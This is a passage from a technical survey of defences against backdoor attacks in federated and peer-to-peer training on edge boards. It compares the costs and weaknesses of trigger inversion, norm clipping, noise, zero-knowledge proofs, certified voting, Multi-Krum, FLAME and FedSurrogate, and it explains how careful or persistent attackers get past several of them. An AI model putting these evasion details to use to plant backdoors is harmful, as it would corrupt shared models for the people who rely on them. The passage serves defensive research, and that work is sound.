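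Energy figures also depend on where power is measured. *RELIEF* read each board's power sensor every 100 ms. *EFFEKT* (2026) connected twelve Raspberry Pi and Jetson boards to two smart plugs and measured about 3.5 kWh for a full training run with two boards active at a time. Each plug supplied a group of boards, so this total should include the energy drawn by idle ones. A defence that lengthens every round would add to that idle consumption. For peer-to-peer training, *Demo* (2025) describes a testbed of three Raspberry Pi 4 boards and a Jetson Nano that records processor use, memory, traffic, power and energy. Running such a testbed with and without a defence would show how much the defence adds to each.

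All of these boards are far more powerful than a microcontroller, and none is a phone. *AdvScan* (2026) runs on microcontrollers and needs about 2.6 ms per input, but it uses the chip's power consumption to detect adversarial examples while a model is in use and does not inspect models for backdoors.

### Timings from larger machines

Many published timings of defences come from servers or data-centre GPUs. In the 2019 study, Neural Cleanse took an average of 912 seconds on a Tesla M60, a data-centre GPU. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tested defences for models that detect network intrusions. The defences added at most 9.8 seconds of server work to runs of about 230 to 330 seconds, most of which the nodes spent on training. That is little extra work for a server, but it could be a lot for a peer.

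Some checks need so little computation that even a much slower machine could probably run them. Yu, Yin and colleagues propose HTell, which feeds random numbers into a model's last layers and looks for a class with an unusually strong response. It needs no images or backward passes and takes 12.69 ms per model on average. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which examines only the last layer's weights and biases. It takes about 1 ms on an ordinary processor, regardless of the number of classes.

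In large tests, HTell detected 99.03% of models with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2.11% of clean ones. DFBScanner detected 97.17% and wrongly flagged 0.95%. If errors were independent, a node that checks ten honest neighbours every round would wrongly flag at least one in about 19% of rounds with HTell and 9% with DFBScanner.

Uneven data could make this worse. Both methods look for a class that the last layers favour, and an honest node whose data is mostly stop signs may also produce layers that favour one class. The published error rates are for finished models, so a defender would need to measure them again on updates from nodes with uneven data.

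### Bandwidth and memory

A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million 32-bit parameters is about 45 MB. Ten neighbours therefore send a node about 450 MB per round, which takes six minutes at 10 Mbit/s. If the node has to send its own model to each of them over the same link, that takes another six minutes. On the Raspberry Pi 5, exchanging models would then take about twice as long as a local epoch.

If a round lasts 30 minutes, the Pi has about twelve minutes left after six minutes of training and twelve of communication, enough for some 13,000 passes. Trigger inversion takes 10,000 passes per model, so the Pi can check one neighbour's model per round. Checking models it has already received adds no traffic, but exchanging findings with other nodes does.

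Training already takes several times the model's own size in memory. The model takes 45 MB, its gradients another 45 MB, and Adam, a common optimizer, stores two more numbers per parameter, which adds 90 MB. The total is 180 MB before counting the images, the intermediate results and the software. For a larger ResNet-18 with 25.2 million parameters, Waykole and Lone measured a peak of 754 MiB. Storing Adam's numbers in 8 bits lowered the peak to 644 MiB, which frees just enough memory to hold one neighbour's copy of that model, but it made each training step 55% slower.

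The extra memory a defence needs depends on how it combines the updates. Averaging needs only a running total, so the node can add each model as it arrives and then delete it. Rules that compare all the updates need access to all of them. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) reports that two defences, IRLS and RLR, ran out of memory in a test with 20 nodes because they had to handle 20 copies of the model.

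A node with enough flash storage can avoid this for some rules. To compute a median, for example, it can load the same million parameters from each of ten models, which takes 40 MB, and then move on to the next million. It can add up distances between models in the same way. This saves memory but takes longer, because the node must write and read 450 MB every round.

Defences that use past behaviour also need storage. *Gradient Purification* (2025), a defence for peer-to-peer training, keeps one record per neighbour, sends no extra data and adds a single matrix operation per iteration. It describes the memory requirement as minimal, but if each record is as large as the model, ten records for a 45 MB model would take 450 MB. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) keeps such histories at the server, where memory use grows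 in proportion to the number of nodes. The nodes then don't have to store them, but this isn't possible in peer-to-peer training, which has no server.

### What a few clean samples can show

Suppose a node tests a neighbour's model on 20 stop signs and the model gets all of them right. The true error rate on stop signs could still be well above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

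$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Tests without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation applies only to the kind of input tested. A model that classifies twenty ordinary stop signs correctly could still misclassify every stop sign with a yellow square on it.

The tests must also be independent, so twenty video frames of the same stop sign are little better than a single frame. Waykole and Lone had the same problem with motion data from phones and watches, because neighbouring stretches of a recording are highly similar. They kept 16 consecutive stretches together when dividing the data, so that near-copies were less likely to appear in both the training set and the test set.

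Trigger inversion needs a similar precaution. With only ten images, the search may find a pattern that works on those ten but on few others. The node should therefore test the pattern on images not used in the search. If the pattern changes the answer on ten out of ten new images, it probably works on at least 74% of such images, by the same calculation. A node with 20 clean images would have to reserve half of them for this test.

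A node with no examples of a class can't test how a model classifies images of that class. It can still search for a pattern that sends its other images to the missing class. But a node with no warning signs would miss a backdoor that only turns warning signs into speed limits. Gaps like this are likely when data is very uneven. In one of Waykole and Lone's splits of CIFAR-10, a node's most common class made up 65.7% of its data on average. If a node with that share set aside 20 images at random, about 13 would come from that class and about seven from the other nine classes combined.

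### Compressed, sparse, late and partial updates

Nodes with slow links often send less than a full model, which can make honest updates harder to compare.

Rounding each number to 8 bits saves bandwidth. In the format that Waykole and Lone use for Adam's numbers, each block of 64 values shares one scale and takes 72 bytes instead of 256. The same format would cut the 450 MB of updates from ten neighbours to about 126 MB. The rounding error is at most 1/510 of the range of values in the block. Differences between updates no longer mean much if they are smaller than this error, so a defender should set any distance threshold using compressed updates. Compression also takes computing time. In *FedX*'s comparison, two methods that compress on the device spent 30% to 49% longer on computation there.

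A node can also send only its largest changes. Suppose two honest nodes' updates change four parameters by (5, 4, 3, 1) and (3, 4, 5, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.92, where 1 means identical directions. If each node sends only its largest change, the server receives (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 0), which have a similarity of zero. A defence that excludes updates pointing in unusual directions could then reject both nodes. Each update's length also falls from 7.1 to 5, so a limit on length that suits full updates is too loose for sparse ones.

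Late updates cause a different error. Suppose a node receives a parameter at 0.40 and trains it to 0.45, while the parameter's value in the shared model moves to 0.55. The node's change was +0.05, but a server that subtracts the current value gets the wrong sign, −0.10. To avoid this, the server has to keep older versions of the model and know which one each node started from. Even then, the late update comes from training a different version of the model than the other nodes trained.

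A server may refuse late updates. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, lists timeouts and limits on local training time among the constraints of real systems. Attackers have to meet these deadlines too. But a defensive check that takes 26 minutes on a Raspberry Pi could make the honest node it protects miss the deadline, and the server could then refuse that node's update.

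A receiver may be unable to compare partial updates. If one node sends only the first layers of a model and another sends only the last, the updates have no parameters in common. The receiver also can't test the accuracy of either part on its own.

### BR-FEEL: learning from fragments without copying them

*BR-FEEL* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for peer-to-peer training in which nodes share partial updates, called fragments. In a demonstration with four honest nodes and one compromised node, each honest node shared at most two layers of a four-layer digit recogniser. The attack success rate still approached 100%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 97%.

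A fragment from a compromised node may do nothing unusual until the receiver puts it into a complete model. Two attackers can also split a backdoor so that it works only when both their fragments are present. A node with fragments from nine others would have to test up to 511 combinations to rule this out. Qi and colleagues therefore don't try to identify bad fragments.

Instead, each honest node keeps two complete models, a local model and a "twin". The node averages the incoming fragments with its own parameters, position by position, and the result becomes the twin, which may well contain a backdoor. In ordinary fragment sharing, the node would continue training from this average. In BR-FEEL, the local model never takes in another node's parameters and only learns to imitate the twin's outputs on the node's own clean data, a technique known as knowledge distillation. The training loss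 for the local model is

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{twin}}.$$

The first term measures errors against the true labels, the second measures how far the local model's outputs are from the twin's, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The twin should behave normally on these images because they don't contain the trigger. The local model can therefore learn what the twin has gained from other nodes without training on outputs that the backdoor has altered.

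The main experiments used ten fully connected nodes, two of them compromised. The attackers trained only the layers that at least one of them would share, so that the whole backdoor was in the fragments they sent. The results below are averages over five kinds of attack on ResNet-34, a larger model in the same family as ResNet-18.

| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
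|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 93.4% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Median | 94.5% | 92.9% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Norm clipping with added noise | 8.6% | 44.4% | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| BR-FEEL | 1.8% | 87.7% | 1.5% | 82.2% |

BR-FEEL nearly eliminated the backdoors, but accuracy on traffic signs fell by 16 percentage points, so the model misread more than one sign in six. Norm clipping did far worse on accuracy, though Qi and colleagues attribute this to the added noise, so the result isn't evidence against clipping without noise. Fragment size made little difference to BR-FEEL. Uneven data mattered more. Across the data splits tested, attacks against it succeeded about 2% to 7% of the time, and its clean accuracy ranged from about 40% to 90%.

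Even with nine of the ten nodes compromised, the attack success rate stayed at or below 2%. But a node that trained alone would also avoid the other nodes' backdoors, and the experiments don't include such a node. They therefore don't show how much of BR-FEEL's accuracy comes from cooperation, which is the reason to share fragments.

All five attacks added an artificial pattern to images. A natural trigger, such as the green cars in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, could already be present in an honest node's data. The twin would then give the attacker's answer on those images, and the local model would learn to imitate the twin, with only the true labels to counteract this.

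Qi and colleagues ran their simulations on six RTX 4090 GPUs, so BR-FEEL's memory use and running time on an edge board are still estimates. The node must hold a second model in memory and run one extra forward pass per training image. A forward pass usually takes about a third as long as a forward and backward pass together. For the ResNet-18 on the Raspberry Pi 5, the extra pass would add about a minute and a half to an epoch of 5,000 images, however many neighbours or classes there are.

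### From budget to defence

The table below assumes a 45 MB model, ten neighbours and ten classes. The trigger inversion times use the estimates above, with 100 steps per class and ten samples per step.

| What the node can spare each round | Feasible defence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| No room for a second model | None on the node; a server or gateway must limit or screen updates | The server may not see individual updates |
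| 45 MB and a few seconds, no clean data | Norm clipping as each model arrives; a check of the last layer | Small malicious updates pass the limit; uneven data may cause false alarms |
| 450 MB of memory or flash storage, no clean data | Medians and comparisons between neighbours' updates | Sparse, late or partial updates may not be comparable |
| 45 MB, about a quarter more training time, clean training data | Distillation from a twin model | Lower clean accuracy |
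| 9 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5 or 1 minute on a Jetson Orin Nano, clean samples of most classes | Trigger inversion on one model | Nine neighbours go unchecked in that round |
| 88 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5 or 10 minutes on a Jetson Orin Nano, clean samples of most classes | Trigger inversion on every neighbour's model | Energy use and missed deadlines |
| A server with a data-centre GPU | Comparison of all updates; trigger inversion on the combined model | Secure aggregation prevents the comparison; the server may lack clean data |

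## Limiting the influence of any single update

A defence can reduce the harm a compromised node does without identifying that node. The server can cap the size of every update, add random noise to the model, or train several models on different groups of nodes and combine their predictions by vote. These methods apply equally to honest and compromised nodes, so they also reduce what the model learns from honest ones. In *Stability-Based Analysis and Defense against Backdoor Attacks on Edge Computing Services*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) analysed the trade-off between expected performance and the ability to defend against backdoors. In their simulations, a backdoor launched by one or more edge nodes rapidly spread to all relevant nodes. They propose a stability-based defence and report that it works against different levels of attack, even if the defender does not know whether there are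 any attackers.

### Norm clipping

The norm of an update is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If node $k$ sends the change $\Delta_k$ and the limit is $M$, norm clipping turns it into

$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k) = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right).$$

A change of (3, 4) has a length of 5. With a limit of 1, the server shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction.

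With 50 equally weighted nodes and a limit of 1 on each update, one compromised node can move the average by at most 1/50, or 0.02, per round. In the earlier example, an attacker moved a parameter from 0.40 to 0.90 in one round by submitting a change of 25. Under this limit, the parameter would reach only 0.42. If the attacker takes part in all of 100 rounds and always pushes the same way, it can contribute a movement of up to 2, four times the 0.50 it needs, though honest updates may pull the model back. If the server picks 50 of 1,000 nodes at random each round, the attacker is selected only about five times and can contribute about 0.1.

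These figures depend on equal weights. A node that raises its weight to one half by overstating its number of examples can move the average by 0.5 per round, even though its update is within the limit. A server that weights updates by the reported number of examples should therefore cap the weights too.

### Choosing the limit

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues at Google ran an early test of limiting the length of each update. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 nodes per round and an attacker in every round. The attacker knew the limit and wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no effect on clean accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. The limit of 3 was only a little above the length of ordinary updates, since 90% of the honest updates were shorter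 than 2 in most rounds.

The right limit for clipping updates depends on the system. *FTA* (2023) reports that honest updates had a length of about 1.2 in round 10 on one dataset of handwritten characters but only 0.3 on a dataset of clothing images. *DOPA* (2025) tests limits of 1.0 and 0.1. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) finds that a limit of 5 barely affected the backdoors of eight attackers or clean accuracy. Few updates may have been longer than 5, which would explain the result, so it is weak evidence against clipping with a tighter limit.

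Honest updates also tend to shrink as the model converges, so a limit that suits the first rounds may be too loose later. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) sets the limit each round at 1.5 times the median length. This gave limits between 0.24 and 0.86 on digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 on CIFAR-10, and it stopped attacks on common inputs without slowing training. Using the median itself as the limit would shorten half of all updates. The mean would be a poor choice because one attacker can raise it at will, whereas false lengths have little effect on the median as long as most nodes are honest. If 10 of 50 nodes report enormous lengths, the median is still about the length of the 25th-shortest of the 40 honest updates.

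Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure the lengths of individual updates, but the nodes can report them. Lycklama and colleagues think this reveals little about the nodes' data. *SLVR* avoids revealing the lengths by computing their median inside its secure computation.

If the limit is too tight, clean accuracy rises more slowly because honest nodes lose much of their updates. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, this happened at 0.1 on digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. A limit that is too loose lets the backdoor in without hurting clean accuracy, so anyone who tunes the limit on clean accuracy alone will tend to set it too high. It helps to log how many updates the server shortens each round, because if it never shortens any, the limit may be having no effect.

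Using the same limit for all updates works poorly in peer-to-peer training. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) proposes one limit for a node's own update and another for its neighbours' updates.

### Which attacks get past the limit

Clipping works very well against an attacker that relies on one enormous update. Without a limit on update size, a single compromised node planted a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 on digits or by 100 on CIFAR-10. Limits of 4 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped this, even when the attacker adapted its training to them.

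Attackers do better when they persist over many rounds, and how much better depends on the trigger. Lycklama and colleagues compared common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars, with rare ones, such as sevens written in the European style or the Southwest Airlines planes that Wang and colleagues had used. In their experiments, one compromised node took part in every round.

| Target and limit | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
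|---|---|---|
| Common inputs, no limit | Above 95% | Above 80% |
| Common inputs, 1.5 × median | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| Rare inputs, 1.5 × median | 50% after 75 rounds | 50% after 500 rounds |

An artificial trigger turns a common input into a rare one. Adding a pixel pattern to the common inputs raised attack success by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10, despite the limit. Stickers and pixel patterns are the usual kind of trigger, and clipping does not reliably block backdoors that use them if the attacker can take part round after round.

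Attacks also succeed more often when more nodes are compromised. With common inputs on digits, attack success stayed near zero when up to 6.6% of the nodes in each round were compromised, but exceeded 50% at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, half the nodes had to be compromised for attack success to exceed 50%.

Lycklama and colleagues argue that the remaining attacks matter little in practice, because an attacker would have to control more than 1% of the nodes to be selected consistently, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment. This argument is reasonable for phones, but not for 50 factory gateways that all take part in every round, because a single gateway is already 2% of the nodes.

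### Noise and differential privacy

After clipping, the server can add random noise to the average to try to mask the small, precise changes that a backdoor needs. Sun and colleagues added noise with the clipping limit of 5 that had failed on its own, and it weakened the attack with little loss of accuracy on clean data. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the noise's variance, but a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation, which would mean about one-sixth as much noise.

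With enough noise, training satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much any one participant can change the result. Let $S$ be any set of possible final models, for example all those that misread stop signs with a yellow square. Compare training with and without one node. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the level of nodes if, for every such $S$ and every node,

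$$\Pr[\text{model with the node} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{model without it} \in S] + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, a compromised node can't make a backdoored model much more likely than it would have been without that node. The guarantee holds whatever the node sends, as long as the server clips the updates and adds the noise.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of compromised nodes grows. Applying the inequality once for each of $k$ compromised nodes turns $e^{\varepsilon}$ into $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$ and honest training has a 1% chance of producing a model in $S$, one compromised node can raise that chance to at most 1.6%, and five can raise it to at most 12%. For ten, the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the chance at all.

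Some systems protect single records instead of whole nodes. In these systems, $k$ counts poisoned records, so a single node with a hundred of them already makes the guarantee far too weak to be useful. If the nodes add the noise themselves during training, a compromised node can also leave it out.

Strong guarantees reduce accuracy because they require adding noise to every parameter. *DOPA* uses a clipping limit of 1.0 and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0015. If a server added this noise to the average update for a model with 11.2 million parameters, the noise would have a length of about $0.0015 \times \sqrt{11{,}200{,}000} \approx 5$, five times the maximum length of a clipped update. Training can still work because much of this noise falls in directions that hardly affect the model's answers, but the noise is clearly a greater risk for larger models.

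The accuracy lost to added noise varies between studies. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that noise reduced attack success but notably lowered clean accuracy on every dataset. Qi and colleagues also found a large loss when they tested clipping with noise. Sun and colleagues found only a mild loss, but they tested a small digit recogniser and, as they made clear, used too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

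### Proving that a hidden update obeys the limit

Under secure aggregation, the server relies on nodes to clip their own updates, which a compromised node will not do. RoFL, the protocol from Lycklama and colleagues, therefore requires each node to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that a statement about hidden numbers is true without seeing the numbers.

The node first rounds its changes to small integers and sends the server a commitment to each one. The commitment hides the number from the server and prevents the node from changing it later. The server can add commitments together without seeing the individual numbers, so it can still obtain the sum of all the updates. The node then proves that the committed numbers are within the limit, and the server discards any update whose proof fails.

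To limit the largest change to any parameter, a node only has to prove that each change lies in a given range. To limit the update's length, it must also commit to the square of each change, prove that these are the squares, and prove that their sum is small enough. It still needs the range proofs because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Suppose that prime were 101 and the squared limit were 25. The squares of the changes 10 and 2 add up to 104, which wraps around to 3 and appears to be within the limit. The range proof would fail, though, because 10 is above the limit of 5.

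For an update with 262,000 parameters, a proof of length took 157 seconds on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The node had to upload 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server needed about 20 seconds per node to check it. These times and the upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, the weaker machine would need about six hours, and uploading the roughly 3.2 GB would take about 43 minutes at 10 Mbit/s. That rules out the basic version for models of this size on most edge nodes.

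One of RoFL's two ways to reduce the overhead works with a limit on the largest change. The server waits until the nodes have committed to their updates, then asks for proofs on a random sample of parameters. If at least 0.5% of an update's parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling cut the proof time on the faster machine from 154 to 9 seconds, although the upload stayed almost as large. An attacker that exceeds the limit in only a handful of parameters could escape detection, but it would have to build a backdoor from those few. Sampling is unsafe for a limit on length, because a single unchecked number can make the sum wrap around.

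The other way is to train in a smaller space of parameters, which is compatible with the limit on length. With 48 nodes training a model of 273,000 parameters, this cut the time per round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 86% to 82%. Secure aggregation without proofs took 21 seconds per round.

*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any check on a hidden update, not just a size limit. The paper reports 2.4 seconds per round for a digit classifier with 100 nodes, 10% of them malicious. However, EIFFeL scales poorly. The table, based on a comparison by Ma and colleagues, shows how a node's computation grows with the number of parameters $\ell$ and the number of nodes $n$, leaving out constant factors.

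| Protocol | Checks | Node's computation | Exchanges per round | Finishes if nodes disrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any | $\ell n^2$ | 4 | Yes |
| RoFL | Length or largest change | $\ell \log n$ | 6 | No |
| ACORN-detect | Length or largest change | $\ell \log n$ | 7 | No |
| ACORN-robust | Length or largest change | $\ell \log n + \log^2 n$ | $6 + \log n$ | Yes |
| Armadillo | Length or largest change | $\ell + C$ | 3 | Yes |

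$C$ is the size of a small group of nodes that help with decryption and do extra work. Going from 100 to 1,000 nodes multiplies each node's work in EIFFeL by about 100. A node does about 1.6 times as much computation in Armadillo as in ACORN-robust. Published timings for ACORN may not include its proofs, because *OLYMPIA* (2023), which simulates secure aggregation protocols, implements ACORN without them.

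A valid proof that an update was clipped does not verify the data used to compute it, which may include images containing a backdoor trigger. Any attack that works despite ordinary clipping therefore also works when the clipping is proved.

A proof can cover more than an update's size. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), each node proves that its model is close to a reference model in both distance and direction. The server has to train that reference on clean data of its own, which many servers don't have. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server instead proves to outsiders that it excluded unusual updates and averaged the rest by the published rule. This protects against a dishonest server, but the server still sees every update in the clear, so the method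 can't replace secure aggregation.

### CRFL: a guarantee for small triggers

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides a guarantee about the finished model's answers, which clipping and mild noise do not. In each round, the server averages the updates, scales down the whole model if its norm exceeds a limit, and adds noise. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each input.

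For each input, the method calculates a radius. If the trigger changed the training examples by less than this radius, the vote comes out the same as it would have without the attack. For $R$ identical attackers, the published formula simplifies to

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{R\,p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,s\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\bigl(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\bigr)}{2P}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level in the attack round. Each attacker has weight $p$, enlarges its update by a factor $\gamma$, and trains for $\tau$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ on data in which a share $s$ of the examples are altered. $L$ measures how strongly a change to an example affects training. $p_A$ and $p_B$ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the two leading classes, and $P$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can shrink as more honest rounds follow the attack.

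Doubling the number of attackers halves the radius. A clearer vote enlarges it, so a vote of 90% to 5% gives a radius about 1.5 times that of a vote of 70% to 10%. Adding more noise also enlarges the radius directly, but it makes the models less accurate and the votes less clear.

CRFL's certificate is best read as a result about simple models under a limited attack. The proof requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression. The proof also assumes that all attackers strike once, in the same round, and otherwise train honestly, although they suggest that the analysis could be extended to repeated attacks. The value of $L$ in the experiments covers changes to an image but not to its label, and most backdoors change both.

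The method can still run on a neural network without the proof. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tests it against an attack called F3BA and finds that adding enough noise for the radius to cover the trigger stops the attack but causes a huge loss of accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes another certified method and reports slightly better accuracy than CRFL, 73.4% against 70.2% in one test with ten nodes. Voting is also slow on an edge board. A Raspberry Pi 5 would need about 18 seconds per image to run a thousand forward passes through a ResNet-18.

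### Training on subsets and voting

Another kind of guarantee holds for any trigger and any neural network. The nodes are divided into separate groups, each group trains its own model, and the models vote on each prediction. A compromised node can affect only its own group's model, so $k$ compromised nodes can change at most $k$ votes. The winning class therefore stays the same if it leads by more than $2k$ votes.

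Even if all the honest models agree, this takes at least $2k+1$ models, and each can use at most $1/(2k+1)$ of the data on average. For 12 nodes:

| Compromised nodes tolerated | Models | Nodes per model | Share of the data per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 or 2 | 14% |
| 5 | 11 | 1 or 2 | 9% |

Smaller groups isolate an attacker better because fewer honest nodes share a model with it, but each honest node also learns from fewer others. At the bottom of the table, nearly every node trains alone, which federated learning is meant to avoid. Uneven data makes this worse. If one node holds most of the warning signs, only its group's model will recognise them well, and the other models will outvote it.

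Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning*, let the groups overlap so that each model sees more data. With six nodes and three models, their scheme looks like this:

| | Nodes 1 and 2 | Nodes 3 and 4 | Nodes 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model C | No | Yes | Yes |

Every node trains exactly two of the three models, so a single attacker always spoils two. Suppose node 1 is compromised, and a stop sign carries its trigger. Models A and B answer "speed limit" and model C answers "stop". A majority vote would be wrong here, and the model that disagrees with the other two must be right. Each model uses two thirds of the data instead of one third.

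The reasoning assumes that a backdoor works in every model the attacker helps to train, but an attacker who knows the scheme could deliberately violate that assumption. If node 1 poisons only model A, then B and C correctly answer "stop", but the rule wrongly treats both as poisoned by node 5 or 6 and picks "speed limit". A plain majority vote would have been right. The overlapping scheme provides extra data but loses protection against arbitrary behaviour, which was the main advantage of voting.

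Qiao and colleagues tested 12 nodes on digits and CIFAR-10, with one to three attackers each poisoning 5% of their data. Separate groups generally had the lowest clean accuracy, especially on very uneven data. An overlapping design meant for four attackers worked against one to three. A design meant for two reliably handled only one, because honest models' mistakes can look like an attack.

To defend against four attackers, the construction needs 15 models, each trained on four of the 12 nodes. Every node therefore trains five models, which lengthens an epoch on the Raspberry Pi 5 from six minutes to half an hour. With 24 nodes and four attackers, 15 models are still enough. With 24 nodes and eight attackers, the construction needs 495 models.

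With additional models, the pattern of answers can also identify the attacker. In a test with 16 nodes and evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, a design meant to find one attacker identified it 97% of the time. When there were two attackers, the same design correctly identified an average of 0.18 attackers and wrongly flagged an average of 0.82 honest nodes.

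## Screening updates at a server

A size limit applies to every update alike. If secure aggregation doesn't hide individual updates, a server can also leave out those that look malicious, at the risk of excluding honest nodes with unusual data.

### Multi-Krum on five updates

Multi-Krum dates from 2017 and appears in Bouchiha and colleagues' benchmark as M-Krum. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates in a round are malicious. It gives each update $u_i$ a score, the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it:

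$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those closest updates. The server then averages the updates with the lowest scores, for example the best $n-f$.

In this example, five nodes train a model to read traffic signs. Each update has only two numbers, although real updates have millions, and the second number mostly affects how well the model reads warning signs. With $f = 1$, each update's score uses the two updates closest to it, and the server keeps four of the five updates. The compromised node, E, first tries a crude attack with the update (10, −6) and then a careful one with (6, 1).

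| Node | Update | Score, crude attack | Score, careful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary mix of signs | (4, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| B, ordinary mix of signs | (5, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| C, ordinary mix of signs | (4, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| D, mostly warning signs | (1, 5) | 43 | 43 |
| E, compromised | (10, −6) or (6, 1) | 159 | 5 |

Node D is closest to C and A, at squared distances of 18 and 25, so its score is 43. In the crude attack, E scores far worse than that and the server drops it. The average of the other four is (3.5, 2.25), which is what the honest nodes would have produced without E. In the careful attack, E stays close to A and B. The server now drops D, the only node with much information about warning signs, and averages E with the rest, which gives (4.75, 1.25).

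### FLAME: cluster, clip, add noise

FLAME (2022) compares the directions of updates instead of the distances between them. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates and runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and can leave isolated points ungrouped. It then keeps a group that contains more than half of the updates. In the careful attack, A, B, C and E all lie within about 17 degrees of one another, while D is 52 degrees from its closest companion, C, so FLAME would make the same mistake as Multi-Krum. In the crude attack, it would probably drop both D and E.

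The other two steps are meant to weaken any malicious updates that remain. The server clips each remaining update to the median length, which is 5.1 in the careful attack, so E's update shrinks from (6, 1) to about (5.03, 0.84). It then adds random noise scaled to that length.

### How both methods do in recent tests

In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) ran FLAME on uneven data with 20 nodes, four of them compromised. FLAME held the attack success rate to 2.12% or less on four image datasets, but it also rejected 31% to 32% of honest updates. Its minimum group size probably explains that rejection rate. With 20 nodes, the smallest group FLAME accepts has 11 members. If all 11 are honest, it rejects updates from the other five of the 16 honest nodes, which is 31%.

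FLAME also reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, it was 56.75% with FLAME and 69.75% with plain averaging. Uneven data can't explain most of this 13-point gap, because the gap was still 11.5 points on even data. The noise and the small group are more likely causes.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports much worse results for FLAME. With three or four of the ten nodes in each round compromised, attacks succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. These included the distributed backdoor attack, in which each compromised node trains on a different piece of the trigger. FLAME had stopped the same kind of attack in Abacha and colleagues' tests, where a fifth of the nodes were compromised instead of two fifths. Honest nodes were in the majority in both sets of tests, so an honest majority alone does not ensure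 that FLAME will stop the attack.

With just one compromised node per round, BC-Layers, an attack that poisons only the layers a backdoor depends on, succeeded 99.97% of the time against Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum accepted 57% of the malicious updates and 49% of the honest ones, so choosing at random would have been slightly better. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Multi-Krum was worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10, the constrain-and-scale attack, which trains the malicious model to stay close to honest ones before enlarging its update, succeeded 13.88% of the time under plain averaging and 26.76% under Multi-Krum. I would treat both methods only as baselines for newer ones.

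### FedSurrogate: comparing only the layers that disagree

A backdoor may change a few layers strongly and leave millions of other parameters almost untouched, which makes it hard to detect by comparing whole updates. For each layer, FedSurrogate computes the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) over all pairs of updates. It then clusters the updates with HDBSCAN, using only the five layers with the largest average distance. If the largest cluster contains more than half of the nodes, those nodes become the trusted set.

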